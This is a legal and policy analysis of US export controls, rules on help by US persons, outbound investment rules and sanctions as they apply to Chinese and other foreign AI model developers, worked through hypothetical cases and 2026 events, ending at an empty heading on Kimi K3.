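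The other three cases mostly fall outside the rule. The French and Canadian developers in Cases A and D are not headquartered in a D:5 country, so they can rent unlimited computing power unless they have a Chinese parent. The developer in Case C uses Chinese-made chips in China. BIS presumes that the most advanced of those chips are also subject to the EAR, and section 744.24 has no exception for data centres inside China. But BIS already claimed that nobody could transfer those chips without a licence, so the new section adds little to a control that Chinese companies have strong reasons to ignore.

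### The reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model and that its rival Moonshot feared delays if it lost access to overseas computing power. The article cited anonymous people familiar with the companies' plans.

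Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but missed that date. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder for Chinese developers to collect such answers from their models. Companies can take these measures on their own services without an export licence or a claim of jurisdiction.

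The new rule cannot have caused much of the delay up to that point, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres with existing Chinese customers still had most of their 90 days left. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the source said the restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot's forecast depends more directly on computing power. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is the worst case, because BIS may grant some licences and any data centre can still provide up to 12,000,000 TPP without one. But some operators may drop Chinese customers to avoid having to check them, which would make the practical effect wider than the legal one.

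Some operators seem to expect to lose business. The Business Times carried a report that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. Lower Chinese demand could explain the fall, but so could new data centres opening, and a change of this size over a few weeks is weak evidence for either.

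Chinese developers can also respond by using less computing power. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is right, Z.ai has made up for part of the delay to its larger model, and a threshold that BIS set in units of computing power will restrict developers somewhat less each time one of them finds such a saving.

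## What US persons may not do for a foreign AI developer

The November rule can slow the training run in Malaysia because BIS claims jurisdiction over the chips, but it does not restrict an American engineer who works on that run. Section 744.6 of the EAR can restrict the engineer, because it requires US persons to get a licence before they help certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence services, even if every chip, program and file involved is foreign.

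### Who needs a licence, and for what

The term "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, "protected individuals" (mainly refugees and people with asylum), and American companies and their foreign branches, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*. It also covers anyone physically in the United States, so a Chinese engineer attending a conference in San Francisco is a US person only while in the country. A subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is not a US person, even if an American company owns all of it, but its American employees are.

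*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, as it appeared in the eCFR in August 2026, forbids US persons to "support" the listed activities without a licence. Morrison Foerster's list of the November rule's changes includes none to this section. Support includes sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, transferring one within a foreign country, and facilitating either. It also includes "performing any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" a listed end use or end user. That part is much more likely to apply to an AI engineer or a cloud company, since neither has to ship anything.

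A person who sends an item has to know that a listed user *will* use it, while a person who provides a service only has to know that the service *may* help. Under both parts, as elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

Section 744.6 does not apply where another agency already regulates the activity. An American who adapts a model for a foreign missile may need permission from the State Department instead, and the Treasury regulates dealings with sanctioned developers.

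### What the statute would allow

The control began in 1991 to curb the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles. In 2018, Congress passed ECRA, which also let BIS control activities relating to "foreign military intelligence services", and BIS added these to section 744.6 in January 2021.

In December 2022 Congress changed "foreign military intelligence services" to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services" in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. The phrase, which had covered only military intelligence agencies, now covers armies, security forces such as the police, and every kind of intelligence agency. BIS has not yet used most of the added power.

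| Subject in the statute | Section 744.6 in August 2026 | BIS's plans in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosive devices | Covered, except in listed countries | No new country or use |
| Missiles | Covered in certain countries | No new country or use |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Covered everywhere | No new country or use |
| Whole plants for chemical weapons ingredients | Covered outside a group of partner countries | No new country or use |
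| Foreign maritime nuclear projects | Not covered | A separate proposal |
| Military services | Only their intelligence arms, in named countries including China and Russia | Armed forces of arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and work on goods for them |
| Intelligence services | Only military ones, in the same countries | Military and civilian ones in 45 countries |
| Security services | Not covered | A separate proposal |

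The statute does not limit these powers to particular countries. BIS could, without further approval from Congress, require Americans to get a licence before helping any foreign army or police force, including an ally's.

The statute's list of weapons and services does not include AI, computing or commercial technology. To stop Americans from working for a Chinese AI developer, BIS would have to connect the work to one of the listed subjects. That is easy if the developer is building a model for the Chinese army, but much harder if it sells a shopping assistant. Almost any useful product could help an army somehow, but the statute covers activities "relating to specific" weapons and services, and a court that took "specific" seriously would probably require a closer connection.

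### The July 2024 proposals

BIS proposed two rules under its new powers, one on military and intelligence users and one on foreign security users (Covington, *U.S. Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules*, 2024).

*End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a rule proposed by BIS, would have made a large difference to AI work. One of its examples is an American who helps an electronics company in a targeted country develop advanced chips that the country's armed services have ordered. BIS wanted to cover dual-use items that would be subject to the EAR if they were in the United States. Closed weights would meet that condition, so an American who helped a Chinese company train a closed model for the army would probably have needed a licence, even if the army wanted the model for logistics rather than intelligence.

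The intelligence provision was even broader and would have covered civilian agencies, and the private companies that do intelligence work for them, in countries including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. BIS gave IT services for an agency's ordinary business as an example, so running an office chatbot for Vietnam's civilian intelligence service could have required a licence.

BIS also proposed to exclude purely administrative services and some routine work by shipping companies from the definition of support. The proposal would have added to the regulation what BIS called its "longstanding policy" that these controls do not apply to activities involving published information, fundamental research and the other material that section 734.3(b) puts outside the EAR.

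BIS had added none of this to section 744.6 by August 2026. It had apparently not abandoned the idea, because a 2025 Commerce Department agenda listed a proposed rule on US persons' support for military and intelligence users, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. The 2024 proposal had reserved section 744.24 for its intelligence controls, but BIS gave that number to the data-centre control in November 2026. BIS evidently did not expect to finish the proposal before the data-centre control, though it could easily renumber the proposal.

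### The chip-making precedent

In October 2022 BIS restricted Americans' work for Chinese chipmakers without waiting for Congress to widen the statute. It used a provision of section 744.6 that lets it "inform" US persons that they need a licence because an activity *could* involve support for a listed use. BIS can send such a notice to one person or publish it for everyone. It published the notice on advanced chips, on the theory that the chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

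The licence requirement no longer depends on a US person knowing of a link to weapons. A US person now needs a licence to ship or service a foreign-made item, or facilitate its shipment, if they know it will be used to make chips at a Chinese-owned factory that produces advanced chips. For some kinds of chipmaking equipment, they need a licence whatever the end use.

The restriction also had an immediate effect outside China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, told its American employees that October to stop serving Chinese customers while it worked out what the rule required. American toolmakers also withdrew staff from Chinese plants. It is hard to tell how much the restriction slowed Chinese chip production, because BIS restricted exports of the equipment itself at the same time.

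BIS later narrowed the restriction in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS wanted to avoid unintended effects while keeping US companies from supporting advanced Chinese chipmaking. The regulation now exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in countries that cooperate closely on export controls, unless a company from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. The exemption covers an American at ASML but not one at a Chinese toolmaker.

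BIS could copy this method for AI by publishing a notice that helping any Chinese company train a large model could support weapons or military intelligence. The notice would need different wording, because the chip restriction applies to people who authorise or make deliveries or service the equipment, and an engineer who trains a model does none of those things. An AI version would have to cover the engineer's ordinary work, which is a bigger step.

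It might also achieve less. A chip factory depends on foreign machines that only a few companies know how to maintain. A Chinese AI developer can hire Chinese engineers and read most of the research it needs, so losing its American staff would probably hurt it less. Since the theory behind the chip notice is already a stretch, a court might reject the even less direct link between a general-purpose chatbot and a weapon.

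### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

BIS determined in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" military intelligence and weapons uses in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It issued the statement on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule.

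The statement describes three activities that may need a licence. The first is supplying chips to a data centre that will train models for a company headquartered in one of those countries, and the second is switching existing chips to that purpose. The third is any support, contract, service or employment by a US person who knows that it may assist such training. BIS added that it could put a foreign party on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if nobody had violated the EAR.

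Law firms have summarised the guidance differently. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* says it requires knowledge that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Crowell & Moring says it requires knowledge that the model is for companies from China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country.

The difference matters for ordinary work. Suppose an American consultant helps a clothing retailer in Shanghai train a model that answers customers' questions about sizes. The consultant may need a licence on Crowell & Moring's reading, but on Akin's needs one only if they know of customers who would put the model to a restricted use.

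Akin's reading is better because the sentence that introduces the three activities refers to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and the descriptions that follow seem to depend on it. Section 744.6 also requires that knowledge, and a policy statement cannot amend a regulation. BIS could have used its power to inform all US persons that they needed a licence, as it did for chips, but it only warned in the statement that certain activities "may" trigger a licence requirement.

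The November 2026 rule supports the same conclusion. Its computing threshold and case-by-case review would make little sense if an American cloud company already needed a licence to help a Chinese customer train a model on a single chip, and BIS already presumed it would refuse that licence.

### The American engineer in Case B

Suppose the Chinese developer in Case B employs an American engineer in Kuala Lumpur to keep its training run going. Section 744.6 covers employment like hers, but she does not need a licence just because her employer is Chinese.

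Then her manager tells her that an intelligence unit of the Chinese army is testing the model to translate intercepted messages, and asks her to improve the model's translations. She now knows that her work may benefit a military-intelligence user. She needs a licence to continue, which BIS would presumptively refuse, even though the unit has no contract with her and the chips are in Malaysia. The same would be true in Case C, where the chips and the data centre are Chinese, because the control depends on her nationality.

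The law is less clear about an American colleague who runs the company's payroll and has heard about the army unit. Payroll work arguably benefits the unit very indirectly, by helping its supplier stay in business. The chip-making restriction has an exclusion for clerical work, but the prohibition on supporting military intelligence does not, and BIS never adopted the general exclusion it proposed in 2024. The clerk therefore depends on BIS's enforcement discretion, although BIS would be unlikely to pursue such a case.

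The engineer's position is also uncertain if nobody has mentioned the army. She knows that the company plans to publish the weights and that Chinese intelligence services will be able to download them. If that knowledge were enough to break the law, her job would be illegal, and so would the job of an engineer in California working on an American open-weight model, which the same services can also download. BIS has shown no sign of reading the section this way, and its policy on published information suggests that it would not.

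That policy may not protect her fully. The weights are private while she is training the model, and they are outside the EAR because they lack a sufficient connection to the United States, not because they have been published. She could argue that the work is fundamental research intended for publication, but that argument is weak if the company keeps its methods secret and releases only the finished file. If she knows about the intelligence unit while she is working, releasing the weights later probably does not cure the violation.

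### The cloud company

A US cloud company that rents chips to the Chinese developer is providing a service, and section 744.6 sets no minimum size for services. A rental of 700 H100s falls just below the threshold of the November rule, but the company still needs a licence under section 744.6 if it knows that the model is for Chinese military intelligence. BIS said in older opinions that renting out computing power is not an export, but section 744.6 applies even without an export. BIS described its 2025 statement as an update to those opinions.

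If the company rents the chips through a Malaysian branch, the branch is a US person. A Malaysian subsidiary is not, but the parent needs a licence if it provides the service itself, and so does an American executive who negotiates the contract with the necessary knowledge. A subsidiary with its own Malaysian managers could probably sign the contract without triggering this section, although the controls on the chips would still apply.

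The hardest question for the company is whether it knows of a military use. A Chinese name on the account does not establish that knowledge, on the better reading of the 2025 guidance, but a customer's request for a separate system for an army intelligence unit would. Other facts are ambiguous, such as a customer's research contract with a military university, which might be about medicine. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", so a provider that sees the contract should ask what it is for. If the customer refuses to answer, accepting the business becomes risky, though the refusal does not prove a military use.

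### The website and the researcher

An American company that hosts the finished weights on its website provides a service to anyone who downloads them. If it sends them from a server in Frankfurt to Beijing, it also transmits an item between foreign countries. Read literally, section 744.6 could apply if the company knew that the person downloading the weights worked for an army intelligence unit.

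BIS's longstanding policy would exclude this, because the file is published. But the written exclusion for published information applies only to the chip-making restriction. For everything else, the website has to rely on what BIS said when explaining a proposal it never finalized. BIS would struggle to punish a company for following a policy it had announced in the Federal Register, but it could change the policy for future downloads.

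The website could also invoke a different part of ECRA, which bars BIS from controlling exports of items that the President may not regulate under section 203(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That section protects informational materials, and whether weights qualify as such is unsettled. Even if they do, the bar refers only to exports, reexports and transfers, so BIS could say that it is controlling the hosting service, not the file.

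None of these arguments would cover a service provided only to the intelligence unit. If the website's staff helped the unit install the model and adapt it to intercepted messages, that technical help would not be public, even though the model was.

An American researcher who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them for a paper is not supporting a listed activity. If she does the work in Boston and keeps the result private, the new file is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, so the ordinary export rules apply first if she sends it abroad. If she does it in Toronto, as a private project on Canadian machines, the file may be outside the EAR. She would still need a licence to send it to a Chinese military-intelligence unit if she knew the unit would use it, because she remains a US person in Canada.

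She would need a licence in either city to fine-tune the model under a contract with that unit, even if she never sent a file and did all the work on the unit's own servers. She would not need one to do the work under a contract with the Chinese developer, unless she knew that it might help the unit.

The restriction on helping with chemical and biological weapons applies in every country. If a group in France asks a US person to train a model on pathogen data, and she learns that the group wants to make a weapon, she would need a licence to help. BIS would refuse the licence if her help would make a material contribution. If she trains the same model on her own initiative and publishes it for everyone, BIS's policy on published information would probably put the release outside section 744.6, even though the French group could download it.

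## Outbound investment rules and the models they cover

An American fund can help a Chinese developer just by buying its shares. The Treasury Department regulates such investments under Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed in August 2023. Treasury's regulations (31 CFR Part 850) took effect on 2 January 2025. They prohibit some investments in Chinese technology companies and require investors to report others.

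### Who and what the rules cover

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) applies to investors who are US persons, a term it defines almost exactly as section 744.6 of the EAR does. These investors must also report some deals made by foreign companies and funds they control, and take all reasonable steps to prevent others. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct it into a deal that would be prohibited for an American, but the fund can go ahead if the executive stays out of the decision.

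The rules apply only to investments in a "covered foreign person", usually a company from mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau that does certain work on AI, chips or quantum technology. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run there, or if Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies own at least half of it. A start-up incorporated in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese if its founders, Chinese citizens living in Singapore, own 60 per cent of it. A parent company from another country is also covered if it gets more than half its revenue or profit from such Chinese businesses, or does more than half its spending through them.

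Covered transactions include buying shares, making a loan that can convert into shares, entering a joint venture, and setting up a covered business in China. Buying into a foreign fund can also count if the investor knows the fund will probably invest in these Chinese sectors and the fund then does so. An ordinary loan counts only if it gives the lender a share of the profits, a board seat or similar rights.

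An investor is responsible for what it knew and for what a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. A developer's refusal to disclose how much computing power it used is a warning sign.

### The AI thresholds

Treasury divides covered transactions into prohibited and notifiable ones. A notifiable transaction doesn't need permission, but the investor has to report it within 30 days of completion and may receive only an automatic acknowledgement.

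| AI system the Chinese company develops | Investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable |
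| Designed for one of those uses among others | Notifiable |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notifiable |

If a system fits more than one row, the stricter treatment applies. A notifiable deal also becomes prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists.

The main prohibition starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in ECCN 4E091. The notification threshold of 10^23 operations covers even quite small models. A model with 7 billion weights reaches it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or roughly 4×10^24 operations if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. An investment in a company whose largest model was V3 would therefore have been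 notifiable, unless one of the other tests prohibited it.

A company also "develops" a system if it substantively modifies someone else's model. The computing operations used for the original training probably count towards the threshold, because the threshold applies to the whole system, not just the company's own share of the work. A company that fine-tunes a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use is generally not covered.

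Unlike the EAR, these rules have no exclusion for published weights. They also do not depend on whose chips the developer used or where it trained the model, so the Chinese developers in Cases B and C are in the same position. The rules cover the French and Canadian developers in Cases A and D only if those developers have enough Chinese ownership or business.

### The exceptions

The most important exception covers securities publicly traded on any exchange in any country. An American can buy shares in a listed Chinese AI company, or an index fund that holds them, however large the company's models are. The exception does not apply if the investor receives rights beyond standard minority shareholder protections, such as a board seat.

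A passive investor in a private fund is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund gives it a binding promise not to use its money for covered deals. Employees can accept shares in a Chinese company as pay. An American buyer can acquire every Chinese-held interest in a company if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Treasury can exempt other deals it considers in the national interest.

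### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Congress put the programme into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. As the law firm Steptoe explains, the programme had previously depended on an executive order, issued under emergency powers, that a later president could have revoked. According to *COINS Act* (2026), the statute lapses seven years after its enactment on 18 December 2025 unless Congress renews it.

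The COINS Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three original sectors. It also extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while the Maduro government lasted, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Congress gave Treasury 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to write new regulations, so these changes did not take effect immediately.

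Treasury proposed those regulations on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 7 December. Part 850 and the thresholds in the table therefore still apply to investments in early December 2026.

The proposed Part 851 would replace the AI thresholds with a ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system, which the administration now calls a "super intelligence system", as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the definition includes anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots and self-driving cars. Rhodium, a research firm, says Treasury made the change because it recognized that AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models.

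The V3 example supports that reasoning, since the model fell below the main prohibition's threshold and still competed with much more expensive ones. A flat ban would also spare investors from estimating how much computing a private company had used. But it would treat a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners like one that trains frontier models, which is hard to justify given the size of the threat. Treasury could have lowered the threshold instead, or kept the notification requirement for ordinary commercial products.

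The proposal would also widen the definition of a Chinese company to cover any entity whose management a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise. American executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals they direct.

News reports differ on what a proposed $50,000 minimum would do. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, describe it as applying to the whole rule. Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) says investments below it would be exempt only from the duty to notify. If Radar Digital is right, the minimum would make little difference to AI, because AI investments would be prohibited whatever their size.

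### Buying shares in the Case B developer

Suppose an American venture fund considers paying $30 million for 5 per cent of the Chinese developer in Case B, which is planning a training run of 2×10^26 operations. At the speed assumed for DeepSeek's chips, the run would take about 140 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $280 million, of which the fund's money would cover about a tenth.

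If the planned model has not yet been trained, and the developer's largest finished model took 5×10^24 operations and has no restricted use, the purchase is at least notifiable. It may also be prohibited because of the planned model. "Develop" includes design work, and knowledge includes awareness that something is highly likely, so Treasury could argue that the developer is already developing a model above 10^25 operations. The fund could reply that the threshold applies to a system that "is trained" with that much computing, and nobody has trained this one yet. It could add that the provision on joint ventures mentions planned activities, while the one on buying shares does not. The text allows either reading, so a cautious fund would treat the deal as prohibited.

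A fund that lawfully bought its shares before the developer planned such a model could probably keep them, because the rules restrict acquiring shares, not holding them. Joining the next funding round, however, would be a new transaction.

After training, the purchase is clearly prohibited, even if the developer has already published the weights. The fund also could not buy the shares from an early employee, even though none of that money would reach the developer.

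Once the developer lists on a stock exchange, the fund can buy its ordinary shares. Most of those purchases pay other shareholders rather than the developer, but a listed company can also raise money by issuing new shares. According to McDermott's *OISP's publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act*, Treasury allows a US bank that underwrites such an offering to acquire the new shares if they are interchangeable with those already trading. US investors can therefore help fund the developer's next model, as long as they do not get special rights.

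| Stage | Part 850, now in force | Proposed Part 851 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, with an earlier model of 5×10^24 operations | Notifiable, possibly prohibited | Prohibited |
| After training with 2×10^26 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| After listing, ordinary shares | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules can affect whether the developer builds the model. If the fund withdraws before training and nobody replaces it, the developer may have to delay the run or make it smaller. Losing an investor after training affects only what the developer does next.

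The rules apply to the transaction and never control the weights. If the fund breaks them, Treasury can void the purchase or force the fund to sell its shares. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the deal, or $60 million here, and a wilful violation is a crime. Even then, the developer still has the file and can publish it or sell it to anyone without asking Treasury.

### Manus and the first penalty

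The best-known case concerns Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the company's $75 million funding round in May 2025. Treasury was soon examining the investment, according to Proskauer's *Treasury’s Latest Moves* (2025).

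Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. Rhodium says Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, and that the wider definition in the proposed rule is probably meant to prevent a repeat. However, Part 850 applies to the facts at the time of the investment, so a later move should not have made an earlier deal lawful. A harder question may have been whether Manus developed an AI system at all. Under Part 850, a company that builds an agent on another company's model is covered only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model.

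No outcome of the review is public. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion, and American law may well have allowed the purchase because it has an exception for buying out all the Chinese owners. China's government ordered the companies to undo the purchase on 27 April 2026 on national security grounds, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). In August, Manus told its users that it was returning to independent operation (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

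Treasury announced its first civil penalty under the programme on 7 October 2026, against a much smaller investor. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) reports that a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi violated the rules by failing to report it. The penalty was more than twice the amount invested.

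That may persuade other investors to file reports, but it is weak evidence that Treasury can stop a large investment in a frontier developer. The programme also has few resources. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) noted in January that Congress had authorised up to $150 million for it, while Treasury's pending budget request was for less than $10 million and seven new civilian staff.

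### Whether Chinese developers need American investors

The U.S. Treasury justifies the programme partly by what investors bring besides money. Its October proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), refers to "intangible benefits" that often accompany American investment and help companies succeed. A venture investor can recruit executives, introduce customers and make other investors more willing to take part. The rules allow ordinary purchases of listed shares because such purchases bring few of these benefits.

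Manus offers some support for this view. After taking American money, it gave up its Chinese offices and much of its staff and moved to Singapore, which China Money Network says let it get around US investment restrictions. A company would be unlikely to do this if American capital were no better than what it could raise in China. But the move also made it easier for Manus to sell to foreign customers and, eventually, to sell itself to Meta, so the case does not show how much Manus valued the American investment.

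Later events suggest that other investors can supply the money. In June 2026, Manus's early backers, including the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firms HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). That is more than 26 times what the Benchmark round raised. DeepSeek trained V3 with money from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it.

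The Chinese government also seems willing to do without American investors. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the country's planning agency said in April it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely, particularly to curb American investment and acquisitions. This would be an expensive policy if American money were essential to China's AI industry, but the government may have decided that keeping the technology in China was worth losing that money.

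Treasury received about 100 notifications of AI and chip investments in the programme's first 21 months, which shows that some American money was still going into these sectors. The figure excludes prohibited deals and investments that funds abandoned because of the rules, so it can't show how much the programme has reduced investment.

On this evidence, the rules probably matter most to young companies that have not yet attracted large Chinese backers. They are unlikely to stop an established developer from paying for a training run, especially if it can list its shares.

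### Allied investment rules

Few American allies have comparable restrictions. Taiwan has for decades required its companies to get government approval before investing in mainland China. In January 2025 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that EU member states review their companies' outbound investments in AI, chips and quantum technology. Skadden says the EU has only begun to consider its own programme.

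The COINS Act encourages US agencies to help allies develop similar rules. Part 850 adds an incentive by letting Treasury exempt certain deals involving countries that address the same risks themselves. Rhodium expects the administration to use the economic security provisions in its trade agreements to press trading partners harder, partly because American companies are at a disadvantage when European competitors face no such limits. For now, if an American fund has to turn down the developer in Case B, a French fund can generally make the same investment, as long as no American controls the French fund or directs the decision.

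## Blacklisting or sanctioning a foreign developer

Outbound investment rules restrict investment in a Chinese developer, but the US government can restrict many more kinds of dealing by putting the developer on a list. The two main lists are BIS's Entity List, which limits what people may supply to a company, and the Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which imposes "blocking sanctions" that bar Americans from almost any dealing with it. The two lists have different effects on someone who wants to download a listed developer's model.

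### What each list restricts

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide by majority vote whom to add to the Entity List. They need specific facts suggesting that a company is or might become involved in activities that threaten US security or foreign policy, but they don't have to prove a violation. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia because of a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send those companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse one.

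The Entity List restricts exports to a listed developer, so it does not stop Americans from downloading the weights that developer publishes or paying for access to its API. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that listing Chinese AI companies would effectively cut off US access without a licence, but the Entity List alone would not do that. An American would need a licence to send a listed company an unpublished improvement to its model, or to paste export-controlled technology into its chatbot.

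BIS has already listed at least one leading model developer, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), which it added in January 2025. The listing didn't stop Z.ai from publishing models, including GLM-5.2 in June 2026, or from raising money. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the company has since raised billions of dollars by selling shares. It is harder to tell how much the listing slowed Z.ai, because the general chip controls applied to the company anyway.

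Blocking sanctions apply regardless of where goods originate. The President declares a national emergency over a foreign threat under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and Treasury then names the people and companies covered. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a sanctioned party, and may not buy from, pay or provide services to that party without Treasury's permission. The same restrictions automatically cover any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties.

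Sanctions also affect foreign banks. Most international dollar payments pass through a bank in the United States, which has to block any that involve a sanctioned company. The President can also threaten foreign banks with the loss of their US accounts if they handle the company's business in any currency. After President Biden made that threat in December 2023 over Russia's war industry, many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia.

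A proposal in Just Security for responding to Chinese AI companies would combine the Entity List with a new sanctions order and a narrower list of Chinese military-linked companies. Americans may not buy publicly traded shares in companies on the narrower list, so that list could close the largest gap in the outbound investment rules. The list would not affect anyone who uses the companies' models.

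### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the President regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 because it thought Treasury was reading it too narrowly. It now covers material in any format, whether commercial or free. The statute's non-exhaustive list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds.

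That wording supports a reasonable argument that the exemption covers published weights, at least when researchers exchange them for study. But most people run weights as software, and the government has not treated working software as exempt. In 2024 BIS banned the sale of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States under powers from IEEPA. Treasury also states in several of its sanctions programmes that the exemption does not cover exports of software subject to the EAR. No court has decided whether the exemption covers weights.

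The closest rulings concern TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to bar American companies from providing services to it, and two federal district courts blocked the restrictions. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies. The judges answered that users' videos were informational materials and that the restrictions would at least indirectly stop people from exchanging them.

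A company that hosts a Chinese model could make a similar argument about the text the model produces. But TikTok's users were exchanging videos with people abroad, whereas a model running in Virginia produces its text there. Only the weights have crossed a border, so the host would need to show that the weights themselves are informational materials.

Treasury generally limits the exemption to material that already exists when the parties make their deal. A published weights file meets that condition, but answers from a developer's API and versions fine-tuned for one customer do not, because they are produced on request. Even on a generous reading of the exemption, an American could download a sanctioned developer's model but not buy its services. An American who wanted the file could also invoke the First Amendment.

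### The Tornado Cash ruling

Treasury has already tried to sanction freely available code. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' cryptocurrency, which makes it hard to trace whose money comes out. In August 2022 Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. Six users sued Treasury over the sanctions.

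The plaintiffs won in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the President block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Tornado Cash's developers had permanently given up the power to change or remove its core code, and nobody could stop anyone else from using it. The Fifth Circuit held that code nobody can own or control is not property, so Treasury could not block it. Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

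Copies of published weights resemble the Tornado Cash software in one respect, because a Chinese developer can't change or delete a file on a server in Ohio. But Treasury would sanction the developer, not the file, and a company can plainly own property. The ruling might still help an American who has a copy argue that it is not the developer's property. That argument is weaker if the developer has kept some rights over the copy. Sharma points out that the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A right to demand an agreement, and perhaps payment, looks much more like a property interest than anything the Tornado Cash developers had kept. The ruling is also binding only in Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas.

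Treasury's own guidance may be more useful to people who download models. In September 2022, while the sanctions were still in force, Treasury said that Americans could copy Tornado Cash's open-source code, post it online and teach it, provided they did not make a prohibited transaction. GitHub, an American site for sharing code, then restored the files it had taken down. If Treasury took the same view of weights, sanctions on a developer would not stop Americans from copying weights the developer had already published, though Treasury could write a future order differently.

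### The dispute over Kimi K3

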